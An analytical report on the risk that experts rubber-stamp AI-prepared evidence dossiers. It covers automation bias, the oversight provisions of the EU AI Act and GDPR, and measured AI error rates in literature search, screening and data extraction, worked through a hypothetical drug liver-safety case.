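# Rubber-Stamping Risk When Experts Sign Off on AI-Prepared Evidence Dossiers

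## What an evidence dossier is and what the signature certifies

An evidence dossier is the file that an expert decision is based on. It holds the selected studies, the facts and numbers taken from them, ratings of their quality and a summary. Drug regulators, health ministries and research bodies use such files to decide, for instance, whether a medicine is safe enough to sell or whether a health service should pay for it. A named expert then signs off, accepting responsibility for the dossier or its conclusion. Until recently people did all the preparation, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Institutions that adopt these systems tend to answer worries about errors by pointing to the human who signs. How reassuring that signature is depends on what the signer could see, catch and change.

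The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is a recent example of sign-off on a large body of evidence. It synthesizes research on advanced AI. More than 30 people wrote it, and panels of outside experts reviewed the drafts. According to the report's disclaimer, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, "has ultimate responsibility for it", but the text does not necessarily represent his own views. His sign-off therefore certifies that he takes responsibility for how the synthesis was produced, not that he checked every line. That seems reasonable when writers, chapter leads and reviewers have each read parts of the material and could object. With an AI-prepared dossier, however, the person who signs may be the first human to look at the evidence.

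In a hypothetical case, 40 relevant studies exist on whether a drug harms the liver, and 12 of them find harm. An agency's AI system prepares a dossier of 34 studies with about 500 data points (individual extracted facts or numbers). One toxicologist must sign it. She can see the 34 studies but doesn't know that 40 exist.

### How a dossier comes together

The work starts from a question, which reviewers usually break into five parts. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) lists these as PICOS: population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and study design. For the liver question, they might be adults, the drug at its approved dose, a placebo, liver injury or raised liver enzymes in the blood, and randomised trials only. The choice of study design matters a good deal here because severe liver injury is rare and trials are often too small to show it.

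Someone then searches databases of published and registered studies, which can return thousands of records. A reviewer screens these by reading titles and abstracts, then the full text of the remaining records, and decides which studies are relevant enough to include. The rejected records form the excluded pile. In a conventional systematic review, two people screen separately and settle their disagreements, because a study wrongly rejected at this stage is rarely recovered later.

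Data extraction means entering facts and numbers from each included study into a structured table. Papers report results in different formats, so extractors often have to reconstruct a missing figure. Tu and colleagues work through a dental trial of 40 patients that reports a difference of 2.6 mm between two treatments and a p-value below 0.001, but no standard error. Treating the p-value as exactly 0.001, the extractor can derive a t-value of 3.566 and then a standard error of 2.6 / 3.566 = 0.73. The true standard error is somewhat smaller, because the exact p-value is below 0.001. The derived number appears nowhere in the paper, so anyone who checks it has to redo the calculation.

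They also describe the common mistake of confusing the standard deviation (how much patients differ from one another) with the standard error (how uncertain the average is). The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of patients. Suppose a liver trial with 100 patients in each group reports standard errors, and the extractor enters them as standard deviations. Each figure is then ten times too small. The simplest kind of pooled analysis weights each study by one over its squared standard error, so this trial gets 100 times the weight it should.

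A reviewer then rates quality, judging each study's risk of bias (for example, whether the trial randomised patients properly and whether many dropped out) and often also the certainty of the evidence as a whole.

The synthesis combines the results, often through a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average across studies. Say that in one trial 12 of 1,000 patients on the drug suffer liver injury, against 6 of 1,000 on placebo. The risk ratio is 2. Using the formula that Tu and colleagues give, the variance of its logarithm is

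1/12 − 1/1000 + 1/6 − 1/1000 ≈ 0.248,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 5.3. On its own, this trial cannot rule out that the drug is harmless, which is why reviewers pool it with others. Pooling involves choices too. Analysts usually exclude a trial in which nobody in either group had the outcome, because it carries no information about the ratio between the groups, and for a rare harm that can remove many trials. Small slips can also matter a lot. If the table shows 16 placebo injuries where the paper has 6, the risk ratio falls to 0.75 and the drug appears to protect the liver.

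The last step is a draft conclusion: a page or so on what the evidence shows and how firmly.

Once someone has set the question, current AI systems can attempt every later step, from writing the search to drafting the conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration already gives its reviewers AI tools for parts of such work. Organisations differ in how much they hand over, and the agency in the liver case has handed over everything after the question. The toxicologist then reads the dossier, checks what she has time for, and signs or refuses. Comparing one data point with its source might take her two minutes, though that is a guess and probably a low one for reconstructed figures. At that rate, checking all 500 would take nearly 17 hours, not including time to look for missing evidence.

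### Substantive review and rubber-stamping

A review is substantive when the expert can see the relevant evidence, would probably catch a material error, and has the power to change the outcome. An error is material if correcting it would change the conclusion, such as the 16 in place of a 6 in a trial that dominates the average. An expert rubber-stamps a dossier when they would have signed it whether or not it contained a material error.

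This definition leaves out effort and good faith. Suppose the toxicologist would sign 98 of every 100 sound dossiers and 95 of every 100 that contain a material error. She sometimes refuses to sign, and she may work hard, but her signature barely distinguishes sound dossiers from flawed ones. An expert can also rubber-stamp a dossier that happens to be correct, and nothing in the result will show it.

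Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. The toxicologist may have full authority and plenty of time but not know about the six missing studies. She may have all the evidence but only one afternoon to check 500 data points. Or she may find the error but be unable to act on it, because the agency has already announced its decision or will pass the file to a colleague who will sign.

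Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It makes the second condition, the real chance of catching an error, harder to meet than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias is much older than language models and has a long record in aviation, and that psychologists treat it mainly as a problem of misplaced attention. The literature distinguishes two types of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the dossier wrongly marks a study that found liver harm as unreliable, and the toxicologist discounts the study. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the aid did not flag it. For example, the summary omits a table of raised enzyme values in an appendix, and the toxicologist never opens the appendix.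 Experiments have produced both errors, in experts as well as novices.

### What European law requires

The most explicit legal test is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems to address, in particular, dangers that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

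The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
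- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which fairly describes a system that writes dossiers. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

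The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Laux and Ruschemeier find this division of labour lopsided. Article 14, which names automation bias, binds providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, as do many of its known causes, including workload, training, time pressure, and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable for the result. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should still require deployers to counter the bias wherever deployers control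 its causes, because the "competence" and "support" in Article 26 only make sense when read with Article 14. They call this reading plausible, and no court had settled the point when they wrote.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the awareness duty by just displaying a notice. A banner reminding the toxicologist that people over-trust AI would perhaps satisfy the letter of the clause. But they argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure whose effect nobody has checked should not count. Measures against over-reliance can also lead people to reject correct output, yet the only bias the Act names is automation bias. They read this omission as a possible choice to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to the machine.

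The hardest part of their analysis is proving that automation bias caused a bad decision. A single decision rarely shows this, since establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-running the process as an experiment afterward would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions, using evidence such as time stamps that show how long an overseer spent on each decision. They suggest that empirically testing every oversight arrangement for the bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require it. They propose instead that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI.

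Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them that are based *solely* on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. An organisation could try to escape the rule by adding a human who approves everything. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

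The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even where the bank employee had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The court's test is the closest of all these tests to the definition of rubber-stamping, because it depends on what determined the outcome rather than on who signed.

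| Condition of substantive review | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The expert can see the relevant evidence | Overseers can interpret the output; deployers answer for input data they control. No duty to show overseers what the system rejected | Reviewer should consider all the relevant data |
| The expert would probably catch a material error | Oversight must be effective, by competent and trained people. No minimum share of errors caught | Reviewer must be competent, and the review more than a gesture |
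| The expert can change the outcome | Overseers can override or reverse the output and must have authority | Reviewer must have authority to change the decision |

Neither law is likely to cover the liver dossier. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about themselves, and a finding on a drug's toxicity is not a decision about any particular person. The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and *Annex III* of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, has no entry for drug approval or evidence reviews. It does list AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that analyses a case and drafts the judgment, which is much the same work as preparing a dossier for an expert to sign. The guidelines' examples are not exhaustive,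 so some doubt remains about the dossier. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but a tool that summarises toxicology studies for an agency is hardly either. Even in a listed field, a provider can assess its own system as exempt if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a preparatory task.

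The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

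In December 2026, the AI Act duty that most clearly covers the toxicologist's agency is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies regardless of risk category. The European Union softened this duty too. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

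## What errors AI leaves in evidence summaries

The more the AI got wrong in the file, the more the toxicologist has to catch before she signs it. Researchers usually measure AI errors by giving an AI a task that people have already done and treating the human result as the reference standard.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline from a systematic review of 19 such comparisons in the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*. At the median, AI tools missed 91% of the relevant studies when searching. They wrongly excluded 28% of the relevant records when screening, and got 14% of extracted facts and 27% of risk-of-bias ratings wrong. A search that missed 91% of studies would leave the liver dossier with about 4 of the 40.

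These results are for old models, roughly the GPT-4 generation, because the review covered work up to January 2025 and the tools date from 2023 and 2024. The evidence was also thin. Only three of the 19 studies tested searching, and most used a single review or a few chosen for convenience.

Newer models do better, but how much better varies widely by step. The best searching agent of 2026 found about half of the relevant papers. In screening, good systems keep about nine in ten relevant papers. When a person has already chosen the papers, the best model extracts up to 96% of the facts correctly. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-6-luna. The leading models of December 2026 are newer and may well do better.

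### Searching and screening

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven "deep research" agents, which search the web and write a report on their own. The agents had to find the experiments behind a table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The table draws on 19 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the papers on average, with individual runs ranging from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%.

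The test was somewhat harsh because each agent could return only about 20 papers, and a relevant paper outside the 2006 table took up a place without adding to the score. Paywalls may also explain some of the misses. Even so, an agency that relied on one run of the best agent could easily miss half of the evidence.

The search method also affects how much of the relevant literature is found. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a pipeline that reads a whole paper and follows chains of references found about ten times the share that plain keyword queries did.

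AI has made more progress on screening. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a system of cooperating AI agents on 5,614 titles and abstracts about four infectious diseases. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had included 854 of them. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the system kept 27.4% of the records for full-text reading.

Xue and colleagues do not report what share of the relevant papers survived, but it follows from other figures they give. Call the share of relevant papers kept r, and the share of irrelevant papers rejected s. Their "macro recall" of 0.861 is the average of the two, so r + s = 1.722. The system kept about 1,538 records in all, so

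854r + 4,760(1 − s) ≈ 1,538,

which gives r ≈ 0.89. The system therefore rejected about 97 of the 854 relevant papers. By the same calculation, a single plain prompt to the same model kept 91% of them. The plain prompt had the lower overall score because it also let through many more irrelevant papers. A team that picks its tool by the overall score could end up with the one that loses more evidence. Xue and colleagues also tuned their system on these same records, so it may do worse on a new topic.

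*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (Padarha, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) used reviews by the same Imperial College group as its reference. When the open model gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts and then full texts, it kept 81% of the relevant papers. The share kept was 92% when people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts.

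Cox and colleagues searched by hand, because AI searching has a poor record, and then screened 320 abstracts mainly with OpenAI's o3-mini. The AI was about 93% accurate on the inclusion criteria, but it wrongly rejected 14 abstracts, including those of 4 papers that belonged in the final set of 33, about an eighth of the review's evidence.

Teams can miss fewer relevant papers by accepting more irrelevant ones. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tuned a panel of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) until it kept every relevant record in a test set. Only 27.5% of the records it accepted were relevant, but people still had about 90% less to read. The test set held at most 52 relevant records, so the panel might still miss some in a larger set.

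The worst screening result comes from Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research). They compared the commercial platform Nested Knowledge with an earlier human review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. The platform's screener kept 82% to 87% of the relevant abstracts, but the AI identified only 17 of 61 relevant papers at the full-text stage. The platform had no full-text screening function at the time, so the team improvised by counting a paper as included only if the AI found a passage for every element of the review question. That rule probably explains the low full-text figure at least as much as the model does.

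### Data extraction

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Of 384 data fields, both models were fully right in 315, both wrong in 15 and both only partly right in 28. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. Neither model got the other 45 fully right.

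Results vary widely across other extraction audits from 2026. Some use precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of reference values the AI found). F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

| Audit | Model | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues | GPT-5.5, best of seven | Data from 18 papers in the 2006 calcium review, after corrections | 95.7% of facts right |
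| Cox and colleagues | o3-mini | 23 facts from each of 33 papers on Long COVID | 92.0% right |
| Xue and colleagues | gpt-6-luna | Five facts from each of 178 epidemiology papers | Precision 0.74, recall 0.84 |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Nested Knowledge's extraction tool | The earlier pancreatic cancer review | 72.9% right, 13.4% wrong, 5.3% incomplete, 7.9% missing |
| Padarha and colleagues | GPT-5.2, best of five | Published epidemiology reviews | Average F1 of 0.67 |

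Much of this spread seems to come from which facts the researchers asked for. In the Long COVID papers, o3-mini made no mistakes on country, height or weight. It was right only 57.6% of the time on the interval between infection and taking part in the study, perhaps because papers report that interval in many ways. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 open-weight models extract data from 888 papers. Accuracy was 0.97 for the year of publication, but when the models named the computational approaches a paper used, their labels overlapped with the human ones by only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest models recovered 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that people had recorded.

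An AI system can get a perfect score in an audit that tests only easy questions. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) criticises a trial that reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. The model had read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as place and category. A reader could have filled in all seven from the abstract, and none required an effect size or a denominator.

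The numbers that a meta-analysis needs are among the harder ones for AI to extract. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, summarises an evaluation on randomised trials in which some models were very accurate on group sizes but only moderately accurate on event counts. For means and standard deviations, accuracy fell as low as 24% to 56%, depending on the model and variable. A liver dossier depends heavily on event counts and on the means and standard deviations of enzyme levels.

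In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model to extract, in one pass, the results of a cancer trial broken down by a tumour marker. The model made at least one error in 8 of the 12 subgroup rows and left out 2 others. The same model got the whole table right when it worked inside their multi-step system, which re-reads the source and corrects its first answers.

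Accuracy also depends on the prompt and varies between runs. GPT-5.5 reached its 95.7% with a prompt written by an expert. When Romanov and colleagues had the model write its own prompt for eight of the papers, its accuracy on them fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. They also ran every extraction five times. Across all seven models, 19.2% of the facts were right in some runs and wrong in others, so a dossier built from a single run contains some errors that another run would have avoided.

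### Quality ratings and written conclusions

Cox and colleagues report 91.9% accuracy on 22 risk-of-bias items, far better than the older median. But many of their items only ask whether a paper reports something, such as the type of instrument. Deciding whether a trial's randomisation was sound takes more judgement. On that kind of question, they cite Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, who found that Claude 2, a 2023 model, agreed with human reviewers on only 41% of ratings for 100 randomised trials. The models and rating tools differ, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

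*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Four models each assessed 24 papers on whether a relative of a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Seven experts shared the same papers, with three assessing each one. On structured questions, GPT-5's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts', though with only 24 papers a modest difference could have gone undetected. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were too lenient, often judging that a paper met a criterion for causation when the experts did not. All the models were weakest at appraising methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, both of which are central to a quality rating.

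*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested the written conclusions of eight AI systems on questions drawn from more than 9,000 reviews by Cochrane, a respected publisher of systematic reviews. The systems were blocked from accessing the Cochrane answers. The researchers split each AI conclusion into single facts and counted how many the Cochrane review supported, with a penalty for contradictions. They also counted how many of the review's concluding facts the AI covered. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached a combined score (F1) of 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview scored only 0.361 to 0.522, even though they could read the Cochrane reviews. Their conclusions were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review.

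The score of 0.337 is better evidence of incomplete conclusions than of false ones. A true statement counts against the AI if the Cochrane review doesn't contain it, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of the statements were false. Two experts who applied the scheme also agreed on only 69% of the precision labels.

Summaries can also make a finding sound more general than the study supports. Padarha and colleagues cite work by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) showing that language models do this by leaving out details that limit the finding. For example, a summary might shorten "no liver injury in adults under 65 over 12 weeks" to "no liver injury".

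### When the human reference is wrong

All these error rates were measured against people's work, which was sometimes wrong. Romanov and colleagues noticed that nearly all their models' answers differed from Niederer and colleagues' 2006 dataset in the same places. They checked the dataset and found a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature, and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. They corrected these errors before scoring the models.

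Extraction errors are common. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a re-examination of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events, in which 85.1% had at least one extraction error. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* puts the typical error rate of a single human extractor at 15% to over 40%. By these figures, the best AI extraction is probably no worse than one person working alone, although the figures come from different tasks.

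Often there is no clear right answer. In a second experiment by Romanov and colleagues, two PhD-level reviewers disagreed on 20.9% of their judgements about whether papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown tissue models) met reporting criteria. About a third of the data-sharing labels audited in *Core open science practices* needed correction, mostly because the reviewers had defined data sharing differently.

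Agreement between models can point to faults in a reference standard but can't prove them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), two models matched each other in 87.1% of cases but matched the human labels in only 77.6% and 80.0%. The human labels may have been inconsistent, or the models may have shared a mistake. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, an AI judge found only 51% of the papers cited by human authors to be at least moderately relevant. If the judge is reliable, this suggests that citation lists are a poor reference standard for testing searches.

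### Which errors a reader can notice

A fake citation and a missing appendix table count equally in an error rate, but they are very different for the person who signs. This section ranks errors from easiest to hardest to notice, though individual cases will vary.

| Error | Example in the liver dossier | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A cited trial does not exist | Looking up the title |
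| Wrong number | 16 placebo injuries where the paper has 6 | Opening the paper and comparing, or redoing a calculation |
| Misread method | A correct injury count, but for a dose above the approved one | Reading the methods with the review question in mind |
| Overstated conclusion | "No liver injury" on the basis of 12-week trials | Comparing the summary with the limits of each study |
| Omission | The dossier leaves out a table of raised enzymes, or a whole study | Reading the full paper; for a missing study, the file offers nothing to check |

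Invented references have become rare in the leading models. In the search test by Romanov and colleagues, five of the seven agents, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented none. But Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 citations, and another 31 pointed to real papers but gave a wrong author, year or journal.

Omissions are common, but their share depends on how researchers classify errors. Cox and colleagues counted 164 errors across screening, rating and extraction. About half (83) were omissions, 49 were misunderstandings of the text and 14 were inventions, though an error could fall into more than one category. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 120 items from studies of hospital infusion pumps. Of the 21 discrepancies, 13 were misclassifications, 3 were omissions, 3 were incomplete answers and 2 were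 inventions. Omissions can also be severe. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's Deep Research mode extracted only 11% of the outcomes it was meant to find.

As models improve, the errors that remain tend to be harder to see, because more of them are wrong values, which look just like right ones, and fewer are empty cells. In *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications*, GPT-4o left 26% of values missing and got 5% wrong, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro left 1% missing and got 3% wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from filling gaps, so wrong values made up about 16% of GPT-4o's errors but 75% of Gemini's.

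The remaining errors can also accompany correct numbers. GPT-5.5 got 99.5% of the calcium-binding values right, but the seven models together correctly identified the protein preparation a value came from only 80.7% of the time. A toxicologist who compared a mislabeled value with the paper would find that the number matched and check no further. Source quotations can give similar false reassurance. Xue and colleagues' system marks a value as "verified" when the quoted passage appears in the paper, but they point out that the passage may not support the value.

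Rarer errors also make spot checks less informative. Suppose the toxicologist compares 25 of the 500 data points with their sources, which takes her about 50 minutes, and recognises every error she looks at. If 14% of the data points are wrong, the dossier contains 70 errors, and she has only about a 2% chance of seeing none of them. At GPT-5.5's error rate of 4.3%, it would contain about 22 errors, and she would have nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The second dossier is better, but she is much more likely to wrongly conclude that it has no errors.

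## Why a reviewer cannot see missing evidence

Suppose the toxicologist has unlimited time. She compares all 500 data points with the 34 papers, redoes every calculation and finds no errors. She can still sign a misleading dossier, because nothing in it shows that six studies are missing.

In the liver case, 12 of the 40 existing studies (30%) find harm. Whether the dossier misleads the reviewer depends more on which studies the AI misses than on how many.

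| What the AI misses | Studies in the dossier | Studies that find harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 10% of all studies, at random | 36 | 10.8 on average | 30% |
| Half of all studies, at random | 20 | 6 on average | 30% |
| Half of the harm studies and no others | 34 | 6 | 18% |

The last row is the toxicologist's dossier, in which every entry is correct. The AI found 85% of the studies for it, compared with 50% for the 20-study dossier in the row above. The smaller dossier gives less certain estimates, but unlike the toxicologist's, it isn't skewed.

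If the AI keeps a share *a* of the harm studies and a share *b* of the others, then

odds of harm in the dossier = true odds × a/b.

In this example, the screening tool keeps half of the harm studies and all of the others, so the ratio of harm studies to other studies changes from 12:28 to 12:28 × 0.5/1 = 6:28. Tests of screening tools usually give one overall figure for the share of relevant papers kept, which isn't enough to work out the ratio between the two groups' rates. If six of the 40 studies went missing at random, the chance that all six would be harm studies is about 1 in 4,000, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a tilt this large.

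The pooled result also shifts. If every harm study finds a risk ratio of 2, every other study finds 1, and all get equal weight, averaging the logarithms gives a pooled ratio of 2^(12/40) = 1.23 for the full evidence and 2^(6/34) = 1.13 for the dossier. The estimated extra risk therefore falls from 23% to 13%. The studies in the dossier also agree with each other more, which readers normally take as a reason for confidence.

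### How misses become lopsided without intent

The AI can produce this result without anyone intending it if it treats harm studies differently from other studies, even because of some feature that just happens to correlate with harm.

Language could be such a feature. Suppose the drug has been on sale longest in Japan, so most long-term studies of its effect on the liver are in Japanese. A search that works mainly in English would miss the studies that had the most time to find harm. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CocoonBench*, tested ten AI search agents on 200 puzzles with clues in different languages. One puzzle requires an agent to identify a church that has a usable name only in French and a person who has one only in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average accuracy of 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%.

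Sticking to English or the language of the question explained only 5.8% of the agents' errors. More often, the agents tried other languages but chose the wrong one (22.2%) or covered only some of those they needed (37.8%). The researchers designed the puzzles to require more than one language, so an ordinary medical search should go better.

An AI can also leave out a foreign-language study after the search has found it. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models a statement and several English documents, and tested whether each model cited the document that supported the statement. The researchers then replaced that document with a translation. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Arabic. All six models did best in English, and they sometimes cited irrelevant English documents.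 Poor machine translation may explain part of the gap, and these models are well behind today's best.

Human reviewers often leave out foreign-language work too, but they usually say so, which lets readers allow for it. For example, Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), who reviewed the use of AI in health reviews, stated in their methods that they searched only for English publications.

Data on harms also tend to be in places that a quick reading misses. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, cites a comparison of journal articles with the US National Cancer Institute's trial database. The articles under-reported mild adverse events and were inconsistent about severe ones. The guideline also cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% gave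 none on patients who withdrew because of adverse events. This is evidence about how people write papers, not about AI. But if the details are only in a supplementary table or a registry, a tool that reads just the main text will miss more evidence of harm than of benefit. The o3 system that Challener and O'Horo criticised stopped after 10,000 characters, so it would not have reached a supplement.

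Extraction tools skip some kinds of facts more than others. In the pancreatic cancer test, Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found that the share of missing values ranged from 2% to 18% depending on the type of data, and was highest for patient characteristics. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested models from mid-2024 on sepsis trials. The models retrieved background facts well, but even the best made errors in one in five outcome cells, mostly missing or incorrect values. Newer models seem to leave smaller gaps. Vivekanantha and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly left out minor details, such as the range around a measurement, and judged that these omissions would not change the interpretation.

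The wording of the screening criteria also matters, as *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier research. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, models were more likely to reject relevant papers when the inclusion criteria were complex. They applied the criteria strictly, whereas human screeners tend to keep papers with unclear abstracts. With looser prompts, the share of relevant papers that the models kept rose to 98%, but the researchers wrote those prompts after studying the models' mistakes.

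In the liver case, a criterion that asks for "liver injury" might reject an abstract that mentions only raised transaminases, the enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells, and so leave out evidence of possible harm. Strict wording can also make the drug look more harmful than it is, because trials that found no liver problem may not mention the liver in their abstracts, and the screener may drop them.

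Many review tools rank records instead of rejecting them. Abogunrin and colleagues counted 134 uses of AI in 111 health reviews, 88 of them for screening titles and abstracts. Typically, the software learns from a person's first decisions and moves the most promising records to the top. The reviewers then either read everything or stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row.

Suppose the team stops after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and that 10 of the 1,000 records still unread are relevant and scattered at random. The chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is about 0.99^50, or 60%, so the team would probably stop with all ten relevant studies unread. Those studies would also be atypical, because the software ranks records low when they don't resemble the ones already accepted. If the first accepted papers all have the liver in the title, a heart trial that lists liver failure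 among its side effects will rank low.

A second screening model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* describes a review in which two models screened the records and people looked at the low-confidence cases. A relevant study that both models confidently rejected would not trigger a human review. The team checked a random sample of records but could not rule out such misses.

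People miss studies as well. In one review examined in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), both human screeners overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models correctly picked it out. So AI can reduce missing evidence as well as cause it. But an agency that uses one system for every dossier will tend to keep making the same omissions, while different human teams probably overlook different things.

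### Hazards outside the question

An AI can also leave out evidence it was given because nobody asked for it. Psychologists call a similar effect in people inattentional blindness. When researchers added a picture of a gorilla to a chest scan, 83% of the radiologists searching it for lung nodules did not report the gorilla. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether narrow tasks have a comparable effect on AI.

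Shin defines the gap as how much less often a model reports a dangerous finding when given a narrow task than when asked for everything. Shin counts only cases in which the model reports the danger when asked for everything, so the gap can't come from an inability to recognise it.

The main test used 64 short texts that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When asked for all clinically significant findings, all four models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none reported the danger.

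The last result can fairly be read as the models just following instructions, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid anything. Shin replies to this objection that instructions narrow people's attention too. The distinction hardly matters to someone who has to sign the report, because the finding is absent either way.

Shin then ran 24 of the texts on three stronger models. GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, although it gave few usable answers (9 comparisons for the work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction). Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% even when it was told that mentioning other findings would count as failure. The gap is therefore avoidable, and it depends more on the model's developer than on its size.

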